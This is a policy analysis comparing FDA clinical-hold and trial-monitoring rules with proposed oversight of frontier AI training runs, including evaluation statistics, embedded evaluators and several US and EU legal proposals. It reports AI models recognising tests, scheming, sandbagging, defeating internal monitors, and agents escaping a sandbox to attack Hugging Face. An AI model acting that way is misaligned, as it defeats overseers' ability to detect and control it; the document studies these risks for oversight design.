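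Committees usually agree on a stopping rule before they see any results, because people who write the rule afterwards can fit it to the decision they already prefer. A second reason is that repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. Suppose the blood-pressure pill does nothing, and the company compares it with a placebo using the conventional 5 per cent test. One such comparison in twenty will suggest a real difference by chance. If the committee runs the test five times at equal intervals and stops the trial the first time it finds a difference, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 14 per cent, as the statistician Peter Armitage and two colleagues calculated in 1969. It stays below five times 5 per cent because each test includes all the earlier data, so the results tend to agree.

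A committee can bring the total back to 5 per cent by demanding stronger evidence at each look. Two methods from the late 1970s are still in wide use. Stuart Pocock's sets the same stricter level every time. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's starts out extremely strict and relaxes as data accumulate. At look *k* of five, the difference between the groups must exceed

2.04 × √(5 ÷ *k*) standard errors,

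where a standard error is the typical size of a difference due to chance. The table gives the equivalent test levels.

| Look | No correction | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 5% | 1.6% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 5% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 5% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 5% | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| Total chance of a false alarm | 14% | 5% | 5% |

Under O'Brien and Fleming's method, the committee will stop a trial on the first fifth of the data only if the difference is overwhelming. The final test is almost as lenient as in a trial with no early looks, so the sponsor loses little by looking early. Committees often stop a trial on weaker evidence when the drug seems harmful than when it seems to work.

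### The same problem with checkpoints

A developer that tests a model at five checkpoints has five chances of raising a false alarm. Suppose the developer forecast in the training file that the model would solve no more than 20 per cent of a certain kind of hacking task, and tests it on 400 fresh tasks at each checkpoint. A model whose true rate is 20 per cent will solve about 80 of them, give or take 8. If the developer raises an alarm at 94 or more, the chance of a false alarm is just under 5 per cent at each checkpoint and about 22 per cent over all five. The overall chance is higher than in the drug trial because the checkpoint tests share no data.

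To keep the total chance of a false alarm near 5 per cent, the developer can allow only a 1 per cent chance at each checkpoint, which raises the alarm threshold to 100 tasks. Pocock's boundary, which stays the same at every look, is a better model here than O'Brien and Fleming's. Theirs is strict at first because an early look at a trial has little data, whereas a developer can run a full test at every checkpoint.

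The higher line misses more real increases. If the model's true rate at some checkpoint has risen to 25 per cent, an alarm at 94 catches it about 77 times in a hundred, and an alarm at 100 only 52 times. At 30 per cent, either alarm catches it about 99 times in a hundred. A false alarm in a drug trial can stop the development of a useful medicine, but here the developer can run a larger test. It would make sense for the developer to retest at 94 and report to the regulator at 100. Whether the regulator should then stop the run is a separate question about how strong the evidence has to be.

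Real test programmes make false alarms more likely because they run many tests. A developer that runs ten kinds of test at five checkpoints, each at the 5 per cent level, has about a 92 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Its managers could then dismiss a true alarm as the false one they had expected. Fixing the alarm thresholds in the developer's filing makes this harder.

### What a developer can see

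Four kinds of information reach a developer during a run, at very different speeds.

| Signal | What it shows | How soon | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss curve | Whether the model is learning as forecast | Minutes | Particular abilities; gains from reinforcement learning |
| Checkpoint evaluation | Whether this version can or will do a given thing | Hours if automated, a week or two for outside experts | Abilities that testers fail to bring out or that appear later |
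| Reinforcement learning logs | What the model did while attempting its tasks | Minutes to flag, days or weeks to investigate | Behaviour that the monitors don't recognise |
| Security alerts | Connections and file access that nobody authorised | Seconds or minutes | New methods of attack; misuse of permitted access |

The training software produces the loss continuously, so the loss curve is the easiest signal to obtain, though it is also the hardest to interpret. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), the post that proposed shared limits on capability, linked levels of loss in OpenAI's models to new abilities. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully step by step. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw what it calls transformative abilities in mathematics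 and hacking. Nobody at OpenAI had known in advance that those abilities would appear at those levels. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be, and says OpenAI may not be testing for them.

Models may also reach these levels quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted a line to OpenAI's figures and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken nearly three years at the old rate and takes under five months at the new one. OpenAI published figures for only 13 models, all on one dataset, and the fit leaves out an internal model, so the speed-up is more reliable than the exact ratio between the two rates.

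Loss also does not reflect many gains in capability. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that it changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although OpenAI's models became far more capable over that period. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning. Laboratories can hardly compare their loss figures, but a regulator could still use each developer's loss on its own scale to decide when to test, for example by requiring an evaluation each time the loss falls by 0.02.

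### Testing an unfinished model

Checkpoint evaluations address the regulator's question more directly, but outside experts need time to do them. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists how long developers gave testers before recent releases. METR had two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, had eight days with two versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. A two-week test would last about half as long as the 29-day run calculated for 100,000 older chips, and by the end of the test the developer would be training a considerably stronger model. Automated tests are quicker, but they detect only what someone has already thought to look for.

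Tests of an unfinished model may also understate what the finished one can do. A checkpoint from pre-training continues text instead of following instructions, so testers may have to train it further before it will attempt a task. Du (2024) tested models of several sizes on 12 sets of tasks and found that on some of them the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain threshold, even while they improved on other tasks. A tester who stopped just above that threshold would have seen no sign of the ability. Later reinforcement learning can also add skills that no pre-training checkpoint had. A regulator should therefore take signs of a dangerous ability in a checkpoint seriously, but treat a reassuring result as provisional.

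Some models can also recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro transcripts of tests and of ordinary use. It rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test in about 83 per cent of pairs containing one of each. Pachocki expects models to get better at this.

*We need 3rd party training run assessments*, a post from the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues for testing during training as well as at the end to catch scheming, in which a model pursues its own goals while hiding them from its developer. A model that schemes skilfully would pass its final tests, but it would first have to learn how, and its early attempts would probably be clumsy enough to show up in its written reasoning. The post presents this as very uncertain, and puts the chance that scheming would be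 easier to find midway at somewhat over half.

The post suggests starting with an arrangement that gives away few secrets. The outside evaluator writes a fixed set of tests, and the developer runs them on its own checkpoints and returns the transcripts. Evaluators could later examine samples of the training data and the developer's record of what it changed during the run and why. The record matters because developers correct bad behaviour during training. If engineers respond to alarming reasoning each time by training the model on nicer-sounding reasoning, they may end up with a model that only sounds safe. These checks can run alongside training, so they needn't delay a release. Their main weakness is that nobody knows how well they would detect such scheming, because nobody has yet seen a clear case of it outside a test.

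### Logs, alerts and what to report

During reinforcement learning, the developer can store every attempt the model makes and have another model search the records for misbehaviour. The volume of attempts makes this difficult, because even a low error rate produces many false flags. Suppose a model makes a million attempts, 100 of them involve serious misbehaviour, and the monitor catches 90 of those while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. Staff would receive about 10,000 flags, and fewer than one in a hundred would be real. At five minutes per flag, one person would need about 21 working weeks to review them.

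Monitors can also fail. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and reported several new weaknesses in October 2026. A METR employee had found several in Anthropic's system in March. These were skilled people trying to beat the systems, and a model in training may not try as hard. Still, some problems appear only with longer use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed kinds of failure that evaluations before release had missed. OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests.

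Security alerts come fastest, since software can flag a forbidden connection as it happens. But an alarm that looks for known attacks may miss a new one. The agents that broke into Hugging Face left their sandbox through a previously unknown flaw. According to the *Sept 2026 update* (2026) from Not For Private Gain, a campaign group critical of OpenAI, the trouble began when models in training found a way onto the internet, two months before the company disclosed it in July. One of OpenAI's teams then noticed agents in separate sandboxes communicating with one another. If this account is right, people at OpenAI had warning signs well before anyone outside knew, and a duty to report them would have mattered more than another monitoring tool.

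The drug definitions of "serious" and "unexpected" events fit training runs fairly well. An event in training could count as serious if a model acted on a system outside the developer's control, disabled a monitor or copied its own weights. It would be unexpected if the developer had not predicted it in the filing, or had predicted something milder. The rule on animal results is a precedent for reporting failed attempts, because a sponsor must report a danger it finds in rats even if no person has been harmed. The duty to warn every doctor who uses the drug is also worth copying, since other developers may run the same sandbox software.

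The drug deadlines are too long for training runs. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. On newer chips the example run would finish in under 12 days, so a report could meet the 15-day deadline and still arrive after the run ended. For an event like the escape from the sandbox, a deadline of a day or two after any employee first learns of it seems more reasonable.

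Regulators would also need reports of lesser-known incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. The two sides will probably disagree about what counts as an incident, and a definition fixed before the run would have settled much of that disagreement.

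### What developers have promised to test

The early safety frameworks tied testing to compute. In its first version, in December 2023, OpenAI promised new evaluations whenever a model's effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) more than doubled. Anthropic's 2023 policy set the interval at a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind aimed for sixfold in its 2024 framework. If a developer applied these rules within one run growing from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, it would test the model six times under OpenAI's rule, three times under Anthropic's and twice under Google DeepMind's.

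OpenAI's current framework puts more weight on levels of danger. Its rule that a "Critical" model needs safeguards during development works only if someone tests the model early enough to find out it is Critical. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, as a subject for research. Sandbagging lacks the mature tests that exist for hacking.

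Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports, and METR reviews parts of them. METR's reviews of the August 2026 report came out on 20 October and 5 November. These risk reports play roughly the role of an IND's annual report. They give outsiders a fuller picture than a single incident does, but usually too late to affect a run in progress. In a one-month exercise that METR ran early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

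### Evaluators inside the companies

The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit are also the closest thing AI has to a monitoring committee. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes Anthropic's arrangement as of mid-October. Six METR employees have roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly without revealing what they cover.

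SecureBio, which is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August report, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic will pay Accenture, a consultancy, for evaluation work by Faculty, Accenture's AI business. Anthropic and Accenture already have a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators has argued against this kind of tie in an open letter.

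OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four organisations. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms:

- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can sample checkpoints, the model's attempts at tasks and the monitoring records, and it sets its own priorities within that run.
- **Apollo Research** will have six people at the company for four months. They will ask whether training rewarded models for undermining their developers' controls, and whether OpenAI could detect reasoning that led to it.
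- **Transluce**, a research non-profit, will spend six weeks judging the quality of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- **Goodfire**, which studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

METR's assignment comes closest to monitoring a run, though it is narrower than the one METR had proposed. Critics compare all four assignments with Sam Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo's team,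 the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, called the original promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly withdrawing. He had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, so he knows this kind of work, though he is also in dispute with the company. OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

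Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The embedded evaluators see only what the developer shows them, whereas a drug trial's monitoring committee usually sees results that the sponsor can't, because the sponsor doesn't know who is taking the drug. OpenAI's evaluators will also mostly publish reports afterwards, while a monitoring committee can recommend continuing or stopping during the trial.

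Both gaps would be fairly easy to narrow without giving evaluators a veto. Before a run, a developer and its evaluators could agree on the checkpoints to test and the results that would trigger a recommendation to pause. They could also keep a record modeled on the FDA's draft guidance on monitoring committees. According to Hogan Lovells' *How to use a data monitoring committee in clinical trials*, a committee should keep minutes of all its meetings, which the agency may request after the trial, and the sponsor should consider whether the reasons for a recommendation must go into a safety report. An AI regulator would want such minutes sooner, since it may have only days to use them.

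## The hold order: legal grounds, procedure and release

The FDA can order a drug sponsor to stop a trial, whereas a monitoring committee can only advise the sponsor. Evaluators inside an AI company are like the committee, because they can only recommend that the company stop a training run. The FDA wrote the procedure for clinical holds into its regulations in 1987, although some commenters objected to the proposed criteria, according to FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*. Congress added the power to the statute in 1997. Two bills before the House of Representatives and a draft by Anthropic would create a similar power for AI, and the European Commission has had enforcement powers over the largest models since August 2026.

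### What a hold stops

Under 21 CFR 312.42, the FDA can put one study under an IND on hold, or all of them. If a held study hasn't started, doctors may not give anyone the drug. If it has, the sponsor must stop enrolling people, and doctors should take current participants off the drug unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety. Suddenly stopping some blood-pressure drugs, for instance, causes a dangerous rebound in blood pressure.

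The FDA distinguishes complete holds from partial ones, which let some of the work continue. In February 2026, a partial hold closed a trial of the cancer drug lorigerlimab to new patients, but those already taking the drug could continue (CURE, 2026). Apart from hold orders, anything the FDA tells a sponsor about its IND is only advice, which the sponsor may ignore.

A training regulator would probably use partial holds often. It could let pre-training continue but forbid the developer to connect the model to live tools, or allow reinforcement learning only in a sandbox with no route to the internet. A complete hold should disrupt a training run less than it disrupts a patient's treatment, because the developer can save a checkpoint and resume from it. But someone could steal that checkpoint, so the order would have to cover how the developer stores it.

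### Grounds for a hold

The FDA may hold a phase 1 trial if it finds that:

- the trial exposes people, or would expose them, to an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury;
- the doctors named in the IND don't have the training and experience to run it;
- the investigator's brochure is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete;
- the IND doesn't contain enough of the required information to assess the risks.

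A narrower ground allows a hold when a trial for a life-threatening disease excludes men or women who could still have children because the drug might harm their fertility or a fetus.

The word "unreasonable" lets a reviewer weigh the risk against the patient's condition. A toxic drug may be acceptable for people dying of cancer and unacceptable for healthy volunteers.

The most important ground for AI is a lack of information. Suppose the company with the blood-pressure pill files its rat study but leaves out the liver results. The FDA can hold the trial until the company supplies them, even if it has no evidence that the pill is harmful. The sponsor therefore has to show that the trial is reasonably safe, while the FDA only has to show that the sponsor hasn't done so.

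If a training regulator had this power, a developer couldn't benefit from skipping tests. A company that had never tested its sandbox would have to stop and test it. If the regulator had to prove danger instead, that company would be less likely to receive an order than a rival that had run the tests and found a flaw.

A regulator could abuse the insufficient-information ground by always asking for one more test. The drug rules limit this risk by tying the ground to the information that section 312.23 requires, so a reviewer can't invent a requirement and then put a trial on hold for not meeting it. A rule for AI training runs would need an equally definite list of required information. If the law required only "adequate safety information", the regulator could stop any run by calling its information inadequate.

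In phases 2 and 3, the FDA can also hold a trial whose plan is clearly deficient in design to meet its stated objectives. Patients in these trials take risks so that doctors can learn whether the drug works, and a badly designed trial exposes them to those risks for nothing. An AI developer's evaluation plan can have the same fault. Suppose a developer promises to pause if its model solves more than 20 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, but tests it on only ten. A model whose true rate is 30 per cent would pass about 38 per cent of the time by solving two or fewer. A reviewer could find this fault before the run started without knowing anything about the model.

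The FDA has additional grounds for holding studies that aren't designed to be adequate and well controlled. For example, it can stop one that draws patients away from a better trial, or one that its Commissioner decides is against the public interest. A public-interest ground for AI would be very broad, and would give critics who fear political misuse, such as the Cato Institute, their best argument. The FDA has also proposed using holds when an investigator has seriously broken the rules or submitted false information, where necessary to protect participants (*The Use of Clinical Holds Following Clinical Investigator Misconduct*, 2002).

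### From the telephone call to the end of the IND

If the FDA finds a fault that could justify a hold, it must first try to resolve the problem with the sponsor, unless patients face immediate and serious risk. If that fails, the director of the responsible review division, or someone acting for the director, issues the order, often by telephone. The order must identify the studies it covers and briefly explain the reason for the hold. The director then has up to thirty days to send a written explanation.

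The sponsor answers the order with what the FDA calls a complete response, which addresses every issue the order raises. The agency must reply in writing within thirty days and give its reasons for lifting or keeping the hold. Congress set that deadline in 1997, according to the FDA's notice of the implementing rule. The thirty days start only when the response is complete, so a sponsor could wait a long time without knowing that the reviewers thought something was missing. In 2018 the FDA changed its internal manual to set a time limit for telling sponsors that a response is incomplete, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Tweaks IND Clinical Hold Policy As Number Of Holds Rises* (2018).

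If the FDA misses the deadline, the hold stays in place. When a sponsor first files its IND, by contrast, the trial may begin after thirty days if the FDA doesn't object. A rule for AI training runs could use both defaults. Default approval would keep an understaffed regulator from delaying every run, and a hold that didn't expire would stop a developer from waiting out a regulator that had already found a problem.

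A sponsor that disagrees with a hold can ask the FDA to reconsider. It starts with the division that imposed the hold and can take procedural complaints to an ombudsman. It can also request a meeting on scientific questions and suggest that the agency bring in outside experts, and the FDA can refer major questions to an advisory committee. The trial stays on hold in the meantime. Because the sponsor is mostly arguing with the same agency that imposed the hold, it usually does better to fix the problem.

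If every study under an IND stays on hold for a year, the FDA can make the IND inactive. To restart, the sponsor must submit an updated plan and wait another thirty days. If the IND stays inactive for five years, the FDA may terminate it.

The FDA can also propose termination much earlier, for instance if the sponsor runs a trial very differently from its protocol, makes an untrue statement of a material fact or fails to report serious side effects. The sponsor has thirty days to respond and can then ask for a hearing. If the FDA finds an immediate and substantial danger, it terminates first and offers the hearing afterwards. After termination, the sponsor must end its trials and recall or otherwise dispose of its unused stock of the drug.

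A training regulator would have to decide what happens to the checkpoints. Ordering a developer to delete them could destroy computation worth more than a hundred million dollars, but leaving them in place would preserve the model that the regulator thought too dangerous to develop. Sealed storage under outside supervision is probably the best compromise, at least until any appeal is over.

### How often the FDA uses the power

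FDA staff studied all of the roughly 1,400 initial INDs that the agency's drug centre received in fiscal year 2013 and followed those that went on hold. About 9 per cent did, for reasons the researchers sorted into manufacturing, animal toxicology and problems with the clinical plan. In an FDA interview, *How do clinical holds impact drug development programs?*, one researcher said that people concerned with rare diseases thought drug development was too slow, and that the results could help companies avoid common mistakes.

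The FDA puts cancer drugs on hold at a similar rate. In 2020 Manning and other FDA staff published an analysis of applications submitted from 2014 to 2017, summarised in an article reposted by Awesome Capital (2024). The FDA put 75 of 956 products on hold, or about 8 per cent. For two thirds of these, the hold came before a phase 1 study began, usually because of questions about safety, the first dose, the plan for raising the dose or who could take part. The FDA held the other 25 or so products, under 3 per cent of the total, at a later point.

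The same article reports figures that the Wall Street Journal obtained through a freedom of information request. The FDA imposed 747 holds in 2022, up from a yearly average of 557 between 2011 and 2016 and 664 over the next five years. Between 2014 and 2021, holds rose by 66 per cent and applications by 43 per cent, so holds per application rose by about 16 per cent (1.66 ÷ 1.43). These totals are much larger than the 2013 study would suggest, presumably because they include holds on trials already under way and on biological products. The trend also varies by type of product. According to the full title of Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline*, holds on drugs reached a 12-year high while those on gene and cell therapies fell.

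These figures don't show how many of the holds were justified. A hold on a harmless drug counts the same as a hold on a dangerous one, and nobody finds out what the dangerous drug would have done. The rates also understate the rule's effect, because sponsors prepare their applications to avoid a hold.

At the FDA's rate, a regulator that received 16 training filings a year would impose one or two holds a year. It might need more than a decade to impose twenty, and the technology would have changed by then, so AI developers would lack the long record of past decisions that drug sponsors can learn from. A statute on training would therefore have to spell out more than the drug rules do, or the regulator would have to publish its reasons in enough detail for other developers to learn from each case. The FDA is a poor model for publishing reasons, since the public mostly hears of its holds when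 a sponsor chooses to disclose them.

### The FRONTIER Act

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party. The bill would apply to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and would count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total.

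Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as printed, comes closest to a clinical hold of any American proposal. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. "Development" naturally includes training. The order could cover all or part of the work, and could allow it to continue only with certain safeguards, as a partial hold does.

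The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by helping someone with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. "Imminent" means that the risk is present or impending. The standard is easier to meet than it sounds because the harm itself doesn't have to be close.

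The order would come in two stages. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, and could skip the usual notice and chance to fix the problem if the danger left no time for them. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would need a written finding that gave its factual basis, would last 90 days, and could be renewed only on a new finding.

A developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and rule within thirty days of the request. If the developer asks on day 10 and the Secretary rules on day 40, only five days remain to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. If it does lapse, the Secretary can't issue another provisional order against the same work without materially different facts.

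At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supports the order. A developer's failure to test its model would not be a ground for suspending the run, which reverses the FDA's rule on missing information. Instead, the bill requires developers above certain levels of spending and revenue to publish a safety framework and have an outsider audit whether they follow it. The largest must also hire a licensed independent verification organisation, which can see their unredacted records and must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. A developer that neglects these duties faces a fine, whereas the FDA would stop the trial. The fine is up to $1 million a day for each violation, about a fifth of the daily cost of 100,000 chips at two dollars an hour each.

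The bill's drafting has two weaknesses. First, the Secretary must attach a technical assessment to a finding only if the department has published relevant methods, so a Secretary who published no methods could act without an assessment. Second, the bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations. In the example run of 100,000 chips, the model passes that threshold on day 29, just as pre-training ends. Before then, a developer could argue that no frontier model exists for the order to cover. A court might well reject the argument, since the developer is plainly developing one, but adding "or is being trained" would settle the question.

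The bill handles copies better. Unless the order provides otherwise, a hold also covers any version made by modifying the model and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs, so a developer couldn't avoid the hold by distilling the suspended model into a smaller one.

Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day. A person who wilfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years. Courts couldn't review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional grounds. A judge in Washington could then overturn the final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

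The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) confirms that Section 8 would also be the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This would make it harder to repeat what happened in June, when the White House used export controls against Anthropic's models. An administration might still avoid the clause by giving another reason, such as access by foreigners.

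Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, argued in August for adding language on containment after the Hugging Face break-in (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). A containment standard would give the Secretary something more concrete to enforce than a forecast of catastrophe. On 19 November Trahan published a new outline that would let states keep laws stricter than the federal one, whereas the July text would have blocked new state duties on audits and incident reports. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the full text had not come out by the end of November, so the emergency power may also change.

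### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on the same day. It would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order a company to shut down or limit its model. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) lists loss of control among the emergencies that could justify such an order.

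The draft Lieu posted of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to maintain the technical means to stop a model from running and to cut off its users. DHS could use its emergency power only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage. They also include acts that may harm no one, such as resisting a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding an ability or action from a monitor, or changing safety restrictions without permission. The power therefore applies only after something has gone wrong, though that could be an early warning sign.

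The company would have to obey the order while it appealed. It would have 48 hours to petition DHS, which would have five days to decide, and a missed deadline would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Ignoring an order would cost up to $20 million a day, twice the FRONTIER Act's maximum, though this bill has no prison term. The bill sets no expiry date and no conditions for lifting an order, so a company that had fixed the fault would have no clear way to get the order lifted.

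The bill is a poor fit for training. It applies to a company that operates a system, offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. An incident counts only if it happens outside red-teaming or other structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill appeared, began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. DHS could reply that red-teaming, as the bill defines it, takes place in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left theirs. That argument would be weaker for "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define, and it wouldn't make the bill apply to an unreleased model. The list of actions that DHS could order isn't exhaustive, so DHS might be able to order a company to pause further training of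 a released model.

Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the current term ends in January, when unpassed bills lapse. The next Congress will have Democratic majorities of 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so either proposal would need some Republican support even to reach the president.

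### Anthropic's draft

In October Politico published a draft bill, the AEGIS Act, that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damages, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Registered evaluators would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to report such a risk to the Commerce Department. The department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to stop the model, and no other agency could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use.

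Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, wrote that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Both texts use the same harm thresholds, 50 people and $1 billion, but the draft is weaker because it lists fewer causes (it omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons) and because an official would have to persuade a judge before stopping a model. The FRONTIER Act also bars other agencies from acting on the same ground, but in exchange it gives the Commerce Secretary the power to act quickly.

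The thresholds in both texts are open to criticism. An official has to argue that a model could kill dozens of people or do a billion dollars in damage, but the evidence during training is usually a smaller event, such as an escape from a sandbox that hurts nobody. The FDA can act on a significant risk of injury to one volunteer, without having to predict how many people a drug would kill.

An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as giving the government the "ability to block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models". The company said the draft would also require developers to test those models, publish the results, accept independent evaluation and maintain strong security, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more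 than other leading developers had done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Requiring a judge's approval would protect a company from an administration that wanted to punish it, and by then Anthropic's models had been shut down on evidence that nobody outside the government has seen. But a rule that let the regulator act first and go to a judge within days could give companies the same protection.

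After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

### The European Commission

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and test a model itself, through an interface or with access to the source code. Under Article 93, it can then ask a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a systemic risk if testing has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer and make any resulting promises binding. A developer that refuses a measure faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is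 higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, far more than a few weeks of American daily fines.

The Commission's strongest powers concern the market, and it has no express power to suspend a training run. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But the Act's duties on systemic risk cover risks from a model's development, and under the Commission's guidelines a model's life starts with its main pre-training run. The Commission could therefore press a developer that planned to sell in Europe to improve its precautions during training. It would have much less influence over a company that kept its model for internal use.

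### The powers side by side

| | FDA clinical hold | FRONTIER Act (July text) | AI Kill Switch Act | AEGIS draft | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who orders | FDA division director | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | European Commission |
| Standard | Unreasonable and significant risk, or too little information to judge it | Imminent catastrophic risk (over 50 casualties or $1 billion) | A covered incident has occurred | Foreseeable, imminent risk on the same scale, from three causes | Breach of duties, or serious concern about systemic risk |
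| How fast | A telephone call | On delivery; notice first unless too urgent | On delivery; an appeal doesn't pause it | When the judge rules | Probably weeks or months |
| Penalty | Loss of the IND | $10 million a day; up to 10 years in prison | $20 million a day | Not reported | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Covers training? | – | Yes, as "development" | Not expressly | Unclear | Only indirectly |
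| How it ends | FDA accepts a complete response | Conditions met, or lapse after 45 or 90 days | Successful appeal; no other route stated | Not reported | Developer complies, or makes binding commitments |

Of the four AI measures, only the FRONTIER Act expressly lets an official suspend training, and none makes a developer's failure to provide enough information a ground for the government to stop a run.

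### What would lift a training hold

The FRONTIER Act has the best rules for release. Each order must state the conditions for ending it and, if a fix is possible, describe the fix. The developer can apply for release at any time, and the Secretary must decide within 14 days. The Secretary must also lift the order if the work would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk without the order. If a developer with 100,000 chips fixed its fault in ten days and got an answer 14 days later, the chips would be idle for 24 days, costing about $115 million at two dollars per chip per hour. A 30-day reply time, as for drugs, would add another $77 million. Most developers could reduce that cost by using the chips for other work.

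What the developer would have to show depends on why the regulator stopped the run.

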